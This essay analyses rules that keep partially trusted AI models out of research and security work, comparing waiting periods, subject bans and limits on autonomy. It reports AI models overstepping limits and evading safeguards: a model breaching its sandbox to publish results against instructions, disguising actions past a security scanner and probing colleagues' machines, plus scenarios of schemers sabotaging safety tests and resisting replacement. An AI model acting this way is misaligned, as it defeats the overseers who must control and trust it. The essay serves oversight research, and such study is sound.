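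Sabotage of capabilities research can sometimes show up in a model's scores. If a model deliberately holds the research back, its successor may score lower than expected, and people will look for the reason. A backdoor is harder to find because it can leave the scores unchanged. Safety research often lacks even this check. If a model wrongly reports that a new method has removed deception, researchers get the result they hoped for and have less reason to question it. The model in Hubinger's scenario does its damage in safety research, which Anthropic's rule would allow a new model to do from the first day.

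Recent security tests of Claude add to the concern. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. In every case the models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards, and in the incidents Anthropic reported, they could reach the internet only because the test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, but also to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Both faults are worrying in a model that works on a company's defences, even though neither amounts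 to scheming. Mathur reports that Claude is now helping to write in-house replacements for some of the outside software Anthropic depends on.

Enforcement is also a concern. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic draws the line between capabilities work and safety work for itself, and has not said that anyone will check the 14 days or log which jobs used the new model. The writer, who uses coding agents every day, had one ignore a written rule in capital letters. Anthropic has outside evaluators who could check its compliance, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that AI companies are not giving such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

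Better policing would mostly catch people who used the new model for capabilities research and called it safety research, but it would do little about a model that did real safety research dishonestly.

A more promising answer is that people can check much of this work without trusting the model that did it. Engineers can reproduce a security flaw that the model reports, and researchers can run a training method it proposes and test the result on benchmarks the model has never seen. The model might withhold some flaws, but the company would be no worse off than if it hadn't used the model to look for them, provided it didn't treat the lack of a report as proof that its systems were secure.

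The risk is much greater when a company relies on the model's judgment, such as when a model labels the internal features of another model, reviews the code that controls permissions, or concludes that a successor is safe to release. The same is true when a model decides which safety proposals deserve money and staff, though a company could leave that decision to people.

Checking a model's work has limits even for the safer tasks. A scheming agent could propose training that lowers a model's measured deception but leaves it deceptive whenever it knows it isn't being tested. A benchmark held back from the agent would catch a clumsy attempt, but perhaps not a method that taught the model to recognise tests in general. Writing replacement software is riskier than finding flaws in the old software, because the model writing it can add a flaw that leaves the company worse off.

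The AI Futures Project has suggested a further safeguard, which it credits to Hubinger. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. Combined with a lag, this rule could replace a general exemption for safety research, so that companies could do such research only with the computing power the rule covers. This is meant to remove the incentive to disguise capabilities research as safety research, since competitors would benefit from any discoveries. Publication would also let outsiders look for sabotage. However, a company might keep its production code out of these experiments to avoid publishing it, and the results might then be less applicable to the models it actually uses.

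Barring a new model from safety and security work also has drawbacks. An older model would probably take over many of the tasks. If people don't fully trust that model either, the company has reduced the danger only to the extent that the older model is less capable of sabotage. It would also take longer to find security holes, and an attacker might use them in the meantime.

There is a good case for letting a new model do safety and security work when people can verify the results, but a much weaker one for exempting everything done in the name of safety, as Anthropic's rule does. A company that followed this reasoning would have to sort tasks by how easily people could check them, which would allow some capabilities research and rule out some safety research.

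### Distrust of the model or worry about speed

A waiting period is mainly a limit on speed. Under Anthropic's rule, a new model waits 14 days whatever the company learns about it, even if everyone trusts it. If tests on the third day suggest that the model is deceptive, the waiting period alone would not keep it out of capabilities research on the fifteenth. Amodei proposes the legal version as a speed limit. For that purpose, exempting safety research makes sense, because he wants to speed it up relative to everything else.

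Anthropic used a different measure when it had doubts about a particular model. CyberScoop reports that, according to Amodei, the company delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Such a restriction can last as long as the test results are concerning, and it can cover more than capabilities research.

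The AI Futures Project draws much the same distinction. It says that if a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, slowing down is probably helpful, but it is more important to stop using that model until the company has good mitigations in place. A nine-month lag would not require this, and if the company caught the model in its tenth month, the lag would already be over.

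Still, a wait can help with distrust indirectly, by giving people time to examine a model before it starts work on its successor. How much it helps depends on whether they can act on what they find. Amodei's proposed law would partly allow this, since the agency could lengthen the waiting period and the government could block the internal deployment of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland welcomes Anthropic's 14 days partly as practice in using waiting periods. For the wait to also test whether a model can be trusted, the company would have to say in advance which findings would extend it beyond 14 days.

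## Restricting autonomy instead of subject matter

Barring a partially trusted model from research, or from capabilities research alone, means sorting work by subject. A company could instead limit how much the model does before a person checks its work. The model could then help with any kind of research or security work, as long as it had narrow permissions and people supervised it properly.

The commenter who answered the question about AI R&D and datacenter security under *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?* took this position. Both categories seemed "a little too broad" to the commenter, because a company can use a model in either of them sensibly or recklessly. The same person had already written *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), which assumes that people can build AI systems that follow instructions and report honestly on what they do, and considers the dangers that would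 remain.

In research, the commenter was happy for a model to work in containers under employees' supervision, but not to carry out large training runs with little or no supervision. A container is a sealed-off environment on a computer, where a program has only the files and connections it has been given. In security, the commenter thought even the models of mid-2025 could add a layer of protection to a datacenter, for example by looking for unusual activity, as long as the model did not replace people and nobody relied on it to catch everything.

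Those conditions matter a lot. Suppose a security team detects 90% of intrusions and a model detects half of the rest, so that together they detect 95%. If the model then fails, by accident or on purpose, the company is back at 90%. But suppose the company uses the same model for the same work and shrinks the team because of it, and the smaller team detects only 70%. Together they detect 85% at best, and if the model reports nothing, the company is left at 70%.

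Another commenter made a similar distinction for military intelligence. Analysts already deal with noisy and conflicting reports, so a model gives them one more unreliable source to weigh. But the commenter said it would be "super bad" if a model recommended actions directly and no human vetted them.

### Models as employees

The commenter who wanted supervised use compared current models to employees who have certain skills, which evaluations can measure, and a small chance of doing "something completely crazy". Such employees can be useful under appropriate supervision, but an employer would not fully trust them with sensitive infrastructure.

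Employers have long managed partially trusted staff, usually by limiting their authority rather than the subjects they work on. A bank lets its clerks handle money but limits how much each can move alone, and asks a second person to approve anything larger. An AI company could likewise let a model edit code but not merge it, or start a small experiment but not a large one.

The comparison with employees is weaker when a company runs many copies of one model. If a company has 1,000 employees and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a saboteur, it should expect about one, surrounded by honest colleagues who might notice. If it runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a schemer, the expected number is still one, but there are almost certainly no schemers, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that every copy is one. So the supervision has to come from people or from a model that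 the company has separate reasons to trust.

"Completely crazy" is also a better description of a model that goes wrong at random than of one that waits for a good opportunity. Limits on permissions still help against the second kind, because they reduce what it can do when the opportunity comes.

### One task under both kinds of rule

Suppose a company is testing a new model for deception. A script sends the model 1,000 questions and counts the deceptive answers, but it crashes whenever an answer is very long. An engineer wants a partially trusted model to fix the script.

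If the company bars such models from all safety research, the engineer can't use one, because the script is part of a safety test. If it bars them only from capabilities research, the engineer can use one, and the rule sets no conditions on how they do so.

Under a limit on autonomy, whether the model may work on the script depends on how the work is set up. The company would let it work on a copy in a container, with some old answers for testing but no access to the official results. The model would propose a change, and the engineer would test it and decide whether to adopt it. The company would not let the same model repair the live script overnight, rerun every test and send the results to the people deciding whether to release the new model.

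| Task for the partially trusted model | Barred from all three kinds of work | Barred from capabilities research only | Limited autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a fix to the deception test, which an engineer checks | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fix the deception test, rerun it and report the results unsupervised | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Propose a way to speed up training, which an engineer checks | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
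| Reorganise customer records unsupervised, with access to the whole company network | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

As the customer records show, limiting autonomy has the advantage of also closing the routes from ordinary work into sensitive systems. A rule about subject matter leaves those routes open unless the company separately limits access.

However, supervised work on the script is only as safe as the engineer's check. The quickest way to stop the crashes is to skip the answers that are too long for the script. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers are too long and 60 are deceptive, including 40 of the long ones. After the fix, the script would find 20 deceptive answers in 900, so it would report the new model's rate of deception as 2.2% instead of 6%. The engineer could miss this, because the fix is only a line or two and it does stop the crashes.

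An engineer who only wanted the script to run would approve this, but not one who asked what had happened to the other 100 answers. The engineer's job is the same whether the model was lazy or was protecting its successor. This is a point in favour of this approach, because a good check works without anyone having to determine why the model behaved as it did.

### Staged access at OpenAI and Anthropic

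A company can also limit a model's autonomy across all its tasks. It lets a few people use the model at first, watches closely, and widens access as it learns more. In the fullest public example, OpenAI paused and then partly restored internal use of a long-running model in 2026.

OpenAI had built the model to work by itself for very long periods, and it had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in mathematics. The model often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

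In one internal evaluation, the model found a significant improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records built on it. When another firm tested Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model, on the same contest, it also used and credited the discovery.

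In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and carried on. It was open about this in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, so the case is poor evidence of scheming. But it does show a difficulty with approving actions one at a time, since each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

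OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it for the user to review. When OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything the new ones missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

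This is decent evidence for staged access. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed the behaviour, and limited use revealed it while few people had the model. A ban on research would have delayed the discovery or moved it to other work. But the sandbox failed, and OpenAI could not take back what the model had published.

The test of the new safeguards was also fairly easy, since it used situations that OpenAI already knew about. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using, but it timed out and did no damage. In another, the model had no good reason for exploring machines running under its user's account and trying to get into some that belonged to other employees. A supervisor would probably want to know about attempts like these even if they failed.

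Anthropic's delay to the full internal deployment of one frontier model followed the same logic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the setbacks in launching models, both internally and commercially, as "costly delays". According to Mathur, the law Amodei proposes would require every frontier company to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before it began using a new model internally. Anthropic also now considers how a significant new algorithm would affect safety and ease of monitoring before using it in training. That could matter more than any single delay, because a company can't supervise a model well if the way it built the model makes supervision hard.

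*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes conditions for a later stage, when agents do much of the work of AI development. Developers should still thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting training runs without authorisation. They should also promptly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks from the accelerated research, and keep their information secure. These conditions allow a great deal of automation, but a company would fail the first if its staff no longer understood how it trained its models, even if every model had behaved perfectly.

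Staged access inside a company has a further limit. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* argues that if a company never releases its best models and uses them only to train new versions of themselves, it loses the exposure that comes with public use. The essay says no amount of internal testing can reproduce the complexity of the outside world, citing an OpenAI model that turned out to be sycophantic after release. It adds that a training run larger than any before it is by definition unlike anything in the model's training data. A model that has behaved well on a hundred small runs may therefore face unfamiliar conditions when it directs a very large one.

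### The alignment uncanny valley

*Machines of Faithful Obedience* argues that partial success in alignment is more worrying than total failure. Nobody gives a plainly unreliable model anything important to do, but when a model fails rarely enough, people are tempted to trust it with sensitive tasks and discover the remaining failures too late. The essay places almost aligned models in an "uncanny valley," the robotics term for the range in which a figure looks almost human and disturbs people more than a crude one would.

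A more reliable model can do more harm if the company gives it more work and checks less of it. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 1 task in 100. The company knows the model's weaknesses, so it checks all 1,000 tasks it assigns each month and catches nearly all of the ten errors. A later model makes a serious error in 1 task in 10,000. Checking now seems like a waste of time, so the company checks very few of the million tasks it gives this model each month. The later model makes 100 serious errors a month, and the company catches hardly any of them.

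The company could escape the valley if it could keep reducing the failure rate as the stakes rose. The essay compares this with cryptography, where an attacker's chance of success falls exponentially as the key gets longer, so a defender can reach almost any level of safety with modest effort. Nobody yet knows how much effort alignment would take to achieve the same, or whether that effort is feasible. The author is optimistic that better and better approximations are possible, but wants "multiple 9's of reliability" before companies use AI where failure would be very damaging.

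To be 95% confident that a model makes a serious error in fewer than 1 task in a million, testers would need it to complete about three million representative tasks without one. Even that would rule out only random errors, not scheming.

So a company that limits a model's autonomy should be slow to relax the limits just because the model has a good record. One of Marcus's other commenters went further and thought that more capable models should get fewer tools and less freedom, and that a sufficiently capable model that wasn't aligned should hardly be used at all, even inside the company. At that point, limiting the model's autonomy is almost the same as excluding it. Commercial pressure favors giving more capable models more freedom, because they are worth more when people leave them alone to work.

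### How much of the work people still check

Limits on autonomy depend on supervision, and models are producing work faster than people can read it. A simple formula gives the share of agents' work that people can check:

share checked = h × r / a

Here h is the fraction of their time that people spend checking, r is the number of days of agent work a person can check in a full day, and a is the number of days agents work for each day a human works. At OpenAI, a had reached 3.1 by mid-August 2026. The other two values are guesses. If people spend a fifth of their time checking and can check five days of agent work in a full day, they can check about 32% of the agents' work. If a rises to 10 and nothing else changes, they can check 10%. Checking everything would then take each person two full days for every day they work.

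Human reviewers can save time by checking only the work that could do the most damage. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which work that is, and its subject is an obvious criterion. The company could also have models do the checking, but that brings back the problem of copies supervising copies.

Even a person who looks at everything may not be supervising usefully. Another commenter under Marcus's post imagined people "nominally still being in the loop" but no longer understanding the research, or depending on models to explain simplified versions of it. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* similarly argues that when governments use AI, people should stay involved in high-stakes decisions and not become "rubber stamps". In the script example, the engineer could ask about the 100 missing answers only because the test was simple enough to understand.

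In the post *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a former OpenAI employee who had reviewed the companies' public statements worried that nobody was monitoring most internal use, even though models were writing security-critical code and analysing safety test results. The writer argued that people should assume a company could not see all the ways its staff used its models unless it specifically said otherwise. This concern applies even to a company that fully trusts its employees, because an honest employee can give a job to a dishonest model.

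The post explains why internal use concerns outsiders by contrasting two kinds of product testing. A carmaker can drive a faulty prototype on its own grounds without endangering pedestrians elsewhere, but a biology lab working on a new pathogen has to control conditions carefully because the pathogen could escape. A model that helps write the security code meant to contain it is more like the pathogen.

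As a minimum, the writer wants companies to log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming and follow up anything worrying. Because the analysis happens after the model has acted, it might expose a tampered experiment in time for the company to repeat it, but it would be too late to prevent a theft of model weights. For more capable models, the writer thinks companies will probably need systems that can intervene while the model is working.

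A review of public statements can't establish how much monitoring went on, because a company may monitor its models without saying so. The companies' 2026 statements are partly reassuring. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can step in as the writer wanted, at least for that model, and Anthropic has moved staff to monitoring. But according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei also listed monitoring and sandboxing among the weaknesses that companies should use a slowdown to fix, so he presumably didn't think they were good enough yet.

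Monitoring also has to lead to action. In the September incident at OpenAI, an alert came within 15 minutes, but stopping the run took hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

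AI companies face some pressure to interrupt models less. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its new safeguards cautious, and has since been tuning them to cut unnecessary interruptions, which it says doesn't weaken them. When the monitor pauses a session, the user can dismiss the alarm as false and let the model continue. Most alarms may well be false, in which case users will get into the habit of dismissing them.

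SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress more broadly. He says models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more and more without putting it into words. The long-running model was easy to understand because it wrote down that it was trying to get past a scanner. If later models don't write such things down, a company that wants the same level of assurance will have to give them less freedom or find another way to see what they are doing.

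### Work on the limits themselves

Permissions are only useful if the model can't change them. *Adopting new hardware will require modifying security-critical code* describes a reassuring arrangement in which models use a company's computing cluster, but people write its underlying software, including the scheduler, the program that assigns work to computers. A model submits its experiment to the scheduler, and the system stops that job from affecting anything the model has no permission to touch.

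This works best if that software changes slowly. As the post's title suggests, new hardware makes that difficult, because the company has to adapt security-critical code to it. If the company needs the code quickly and its models are its fastest programmers, it will be tempted to let them write it. Anthropic already has Claude helping to write replacements for some outside software.

A person could review those changes too, but a mistake would be much more serious than one in an evaluation script, because every other limit on the models might depend on the same code. The commenter who thought "datacenter security" was too broad also said that people shouldn't fully trust models with sensitive infrastructure. So even a company that mainly restricts autonomy has a good reason to bar its models from some subjects, starting with the code that enforces their permissions.

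## Whether the line between kinds of research can be drawn

A rule that bars a model from certain subjects only works if someone can decide which tasks belong to them. Some tasks are easy to classify, such as processing a customer's refund, but much of the work inside an AI company makes models both safer and more capable, or changes code that every team relies on. A company has to deal with these overlaps every day if it bars a partially trusted model only from capabilities research, but it can ignore most of them if it bars the model from all AI research and security work.

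### Three tasks that are hard to classify

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever scored well. Suppose a company's grader for programming tasks runs each program on a fixed set of tests, and its models have learned to write programs that recognise those tests and print the expected answers. An engineer asks a partially trusted model for a better grader that gives such programs no marks. Training with the new grader will produce a model that cheats less, which is a common aim of safety research. The model will also be better at programming, because it can now score well only by writing programs that work.

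Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to get AI systems to do what people want. The method, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, also helped turn language models into popular commercial products.

Suppose the company wants to know where one of its models picked up a tendency to deceive. The partially trusted model builds an interpretability tool that traces an internal feature back to the training examples that strengthened it. The company also learns from the tool that 30% of the examples had almost no effect. If it leaves those out next time, a training run that took 100 days might take 70. Nobody could have known at the start that a project to study deception would lead to faster training.

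The last example is a security patch. Companies save copies of a model's weights during training so they can restart after a crash. Suppose the program that loads these copies accepts files from any computer on the cluster, so an intruder could swap in altered weights. The partially trusted model finds this flaw and writes a patch that makes the program check where each file came from. The patch doesn't make any model more capable, and it may slow training slightly.

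| Task | Barred from all three kinds of work | Barred from research aimed at capabilities | Barred from research that improves capabilities | Limited autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reward signal | Not allowed | Depends on why the company wants it | Not allowed | Allowed if an engineer tests the grader before anyone trains with it |
| Interpretability tool | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed until someone notices the faster training | Allowed if researchers try the tool on models they already understand |
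| Security patch | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if a person reviews and installs the patch |

The table splits the second position in two because a rule can define capabilities research by its aim or by its effect. Anthropic's 14-day rule, as Häggström quotes it, defines it by aim and covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Under Amodei's proposed law, according to Lifland's post, a new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" during the wait. A regulator could read that as covering effects as well.

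Research is hard to classify by its purpose, because one task can have several. An engineer who wants the new grader may want both less cheating and better programming, and can honestly give whichever reason gets the task approved. Effects are easier to measure than purposes, but only once the work is finished. A rule against everything that improves capabilities would also rule out a lot of safety research.

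### Influence after classification

For a company that bars only capabilities research, the security patch is the easiest of the three tasks to classify, since it is security work in both aim and effect. It is also the most worrying, because once engineers install the patch, code written by a model they don't fully trust will handle the weights of every later model. So a company could classify all its tasks correctly and still let a barred model influence its successor.

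Shared code is only one way that work for one kind of research can affect another. Safety, security and capabilities teams use many of the same programs to load data, schedule jobs and save results, so Anthropic's in-house replacements for outside software could affect all of them. They could also be affected by the company's move to train sensitive models on isolated clusters, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes as a way to make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic could keep separate copies of shared programs for capabilities research, but it would have to fix every bug twice, and a security hole fixed in one copy would stay open in the other until that copy was fixed too.

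Training data is another route. A barred model might write thousands of examples of honest answers for a safety project, which the company might then use to train its next model. Customers can also supply data unintentionally if the company trains on their conversations with the barred model. The AI Futures Project discusses a deliberate version, in which a company gets around limits on its own research by having an outside firm generate data with its model. The firm could also run the model on training tasks, grade the attempts and send back the best. The group suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or any other data they retain from serving customers. A company could still stockpile data before a restriction began.

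Test results carry much less information than code or data, but they can matter just as much. Suppose the capabilities team has ten candidate methods for training the next model, and a barred model tests each one for signs of deception. The team sees only a list of the methods that passed, not the barred model's code or reasoning. If only one method passes, the barred model has in effect chosen how the company will train its successor. The company could have people or an older model repeat the tests, at least for the method it plans to use.

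Advice to staff is the hardest route to close. A researcher could discuss a safety experiment with the new model on Monday, pick up an idea about training, and use it in capabilities work on Tuesday. The records would show a permitted conversation and work done without the model. Ideas can also spread when people change jobs. Parekh writes that Anthropic has moved staff to safety and security from teams such as reinforcement learning and pretraining, and that several of its most senior capability leads are now moving too. If some of them later go back, they will take what they learned from the new model with them.

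A company can't simply block all of this influence, because safety research is useless unless it changes how the company builds models. The tests for deception are supposed to affect which training method the team chooses. The company can instead check what passes from safety research into model development, though this is much easier for a patch or a set of examples than for an idea in someone's head.

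How much these routes matter depends on the purpose of the rule. A rule meant to slow AI progress can tolerate some leakage. When the AI Futures Project modelled a company that spent 25% of its computing power on published safety research and 5% on capabilities research, it assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would. On that assumption, the leak doubles the effective effort on capabilities, but only to the equivalent of 10% of the company's computing power. If the rule is meant to prevent sabotage, the total effort matters much less, because one altered program could be enough to cause harm.

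### Publishing the research instead of classifying it

A regulator would find it harder than the company does to classify research. The AI Futures Project gives two reasons. The company knows far more about its own research than any regulator, so it can describe a project in whatever way suits it. The group also sees "real ambiguity", because it expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. Better access to the company's records would help with the first problem but not much with the second, because an inspector who knew everything about the new grader would still have to decide whether to call it safety or capabilities research.

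To avoid this problem, the group proposes that companies be required to devote a minimum share of their computing power to published safety research. An auditor would then mostly have to check that the company published the work, which is much easier than deciding what kind of work it was. A company could also meet the requirement by donating computing power to outside AI safety nonprofits.

If a company uses the computing power set aside for safety to find a way to train models 10% more cheaply, it has to publish the method, and its rivals can make the same saving without paying for the experiments. A company that wants to get ahead would therefore do its capabilities research with its other computing power.

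This incentive is sensible, but it has gaps. The company must use that computing power for published research anyway, so it gives up only the safety work it might have done instead. A shared 10% saving may still be worth more to the company than a shared safety result. This would be most tempting for a company that was behind, since it would have less of a lead to lose. Publication would also help companies in other countries. The group is wary of having the United States publish all its AI research without an international agreement, so its domestic proposal covers only safety research.

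The plan for introducing the rule partly accounts for these problems. The government would start with a small share, perhaps 5%, so that companies would do little harm even if they effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish the results of every job and all the code, apart from exceptions approved beforehand, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would have the full records and make sure that any progress on capabilities was still made public. The government would adjust the rules until they produced safety progress without too much capabilities progress, and only then raise the share to something like 25%.

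The drawback is still that companies may keep their production code out of published research. Suppose a company tests a way of detecting deception on a simplified model, because testing it on the real one would reveal how the company trains its models. Even if the method works and the company publishes it, outsiders won't know whether it works on the model the company actually uses. Allowing more secrecy would make the research more relevant but would again let companies hide capabilities work. The group isn't sure how much secrecy to allow.

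It rates another plan as competitive with this one. Outside auditors would verify that the company was really doing safety research and estimate how much its frontier models would gain from any useful findings. The government would then adjust the required share according to that gain. Auditors would still have to make the judgement that publication is meant to make unnecessary, but they could accept that the new grader was both safety and capabilities research and estimate how much it contributed to each.

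Neither plan does much about a model's own motives. Having to share discoveries with rivals discourages a company from mislabelling its research, but a scheming model has no reason to care about the company's market share. Publication helps against such a model only if outsiders read the code carefully enough to find what it did.

### Lines that are easier to draw

The AI Futures Project is fairly optimistic about separating AI R&D from other work. To enforce a rule about which models may do AI R&D, auditors would have to decide from what a model was doing whether it was conducting or assisting with such research, which the group thinks "seems doable with some iteration". This is consistent with its doubts about separating safety from capabilities research, because AI R&D includes both. The new grader and the interpretability tool are plainly AI R&D. The security patch is less clear, but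 an auditor could reasonably count any change to training software as AI R&D.

This also explains why the group would drop the exemption for safety research if companies gamed it. Auditors would then only have to tell AI research from other work, which is the easier line to draw. A proposal in California relies on much the same line. Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that it would let the state cap the computing power a company may use for AI research done by AIs.

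An auditor would still have to be inside the company. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which exempted underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Sorting the work from inside would also be a huge job. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI could help, since an auditor can shut down a copy of a model and wipe its memory, which protects the company's secrets. But the auditor would need a trustworthy model for this, because a scheming model could label its own copies' research as routine work.

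annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes a still simpler line. Before using a new version of a model for anything except safety testing, a company would have to send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the version's exact weights) and wait a minimum number of days. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. Sending the hash would establish which version the company had registered and when.

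Under this rule, people may work on the new model, but the model may not do the company's other work. This is much easier to enforce than a distinction between two kinds of research. It would bar the model from all three tasks in the table, and from drafting contracts too. But the company would also give up more, because it couldn't use the model to look for security holes during the wait. If the company still had doubts about the model when the wait ended, it would need another rule.

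A company or government could instead sort research by how dangerous it is. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend incentives for companies to move resources away from the riskiest research once automated AI R&D passes a threshold at which severe risks are likely. The resources would go towards making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Sorting by danger avoids arguments about a project's purpose, and it might treat the security patch as more sensitive than a small experiment on training speed, which seems right. But people disagree about how dangerous research is at least as much as they disagree about which category it belongs to.

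### Who draws the line

A Tech Trenches writer complains that Anthropic currently decides for itself which work its 14-day rule covers. The writer notes that, according to Amodei's essay, an evaluator could judge where the line falls, but also quotes Amodei's remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei was arguing for legislation, but the writer thinks the remark describes the 14-day rule perfectly.

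How much this objection matters depends on how many tasks are ambiguous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staff want to give a new model 1,000 research and security tasks during the wait. Of these, 300 are clearly capabilities research, 300 are clearly safety or security work, and 400 mix the two. A company that counts every mixed task as safety or security work would bar the model from 30% of the tasks, while a strict outsider who counts them all as capabilities research would bar it from 70%. Both could say they had applied the same rule. Staff eager to use the new model could reach the lower figure without lying, by classifying each mixed task as safety or security work whenever there was doubt.

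Anthropic's other disclosures raise a similar concern. In September, Amodei wrote about the company's model cards and risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singles out this line as an important admission. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, alongside the policy it treats as the real one. He worries that any company could game a required risk report. None of this is evidence that Anthropic has misapplied its 14-day rule.

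The company could answer much of the criticism without first defining capabilities research. It could log every job that used the new model during the wait, with the reason for allowing it, and show the log to an outside evaluator, who could then reclassify the doubtful jobs and see how much difference that made. Anthropic must already do some sorting of this kind. Tech Trenches cites a company index in which Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February, and calculating that figure requires deciding what counts as AI R&D.

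### Which mistakes cost most

A company that wants to keep partially trusted models out of all three kinds of work should worry most about letting one in by mistake. In the earlier example, the expected loss was half a unit for each sensitive task and 0.0005 units for each ordinary one, so wrongly letting the model do one sensitive task was as bad as giving it a thousand more ordinary ones. If the company wrongly bars the model from an ordinary task, it loses only the model's help with that task. On those numbers, the company should bar the model whenever it is unsure about a task, as long as the doubtful tasks are a small part of its ordinary work.

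If the company bars only capabilities research, and does so to limit speed, individual mistakes matter much less. A wrongly barred task goes to an older model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about 37 days, because the older model is "only slightly behind". A wrongly admitted task speeds up capabilities research a little. But a consistent bias towards admitting mixed tasks could leave the rule with almost no effect.

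Urgent security work is an exception, since a day's delay in fixing a vulnerability might let an intruder in. Even annawang's stricter rule would let the auditor release one named version of a model early for a specific incident.

The same narrow rule needs much stricter classification if it is meant to prevent sabotage, because even one wrongly permitted task could be serious. Strict classification would still leave a large gap, because the rule permits the security patch, and a hidden flaw in the patch would do the same damage however carefully the company had classified it.

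A company that limits the model's autonomy doesn't need to decide whether the grader is safety research or capabilities research. The worst mistake is to let the model work unsupervised on something that needed a check. Checking too much is also a mistake, because people can review only a fraction of what agents produce. An engineer who spends an hour reviewing a harmless formatting change has less time to review the program that loads the weights.

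## Whether such models would sabotage the work, and whether anyone would notice

Letting a model into a restricted task does little harm if the model would do that task honestly. The value of a domain restriction therefore depends on how likely partially trusted models are to sabotage research and how likely people are to catch them. Researchers have tested this by giving models safety research to do and looking for sabotage. AI companies have also published cases of their own agents misbehaving during real work.

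### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how four Claude models behaved as research agents inside a simulated AI company. Its paper, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, covers Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. In each of 297 scenarios, the model had to complete a whole task without human help. Other models then read the record for signs of sabotage, and people reviewed the verdicts. The scenarios differed in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the research threatened the tested model's continued operation.

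*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier version of the test, used on older models, varied the motive for the research, the task and the threat of replacement. Some scenarios had a safety motive that a model might object to, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves or less quick to report people to the authorities, while others had an ordinary motive, such as improving a model's mathematics. The task might be to write training data, summarise experiments or choose a monitor. To create a threat of replacement, the testers gave the model being changed the same name as the model doing the work. To remove the threat, they called it "the experimental candidate model", although the model doing the work could still have seen the candidate as its replacement.

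Suppose a model writes good training data in every scenario except those where the data would make a model with its own name less inclined to preserve itself. That would look much more like self-protection than carelessness.

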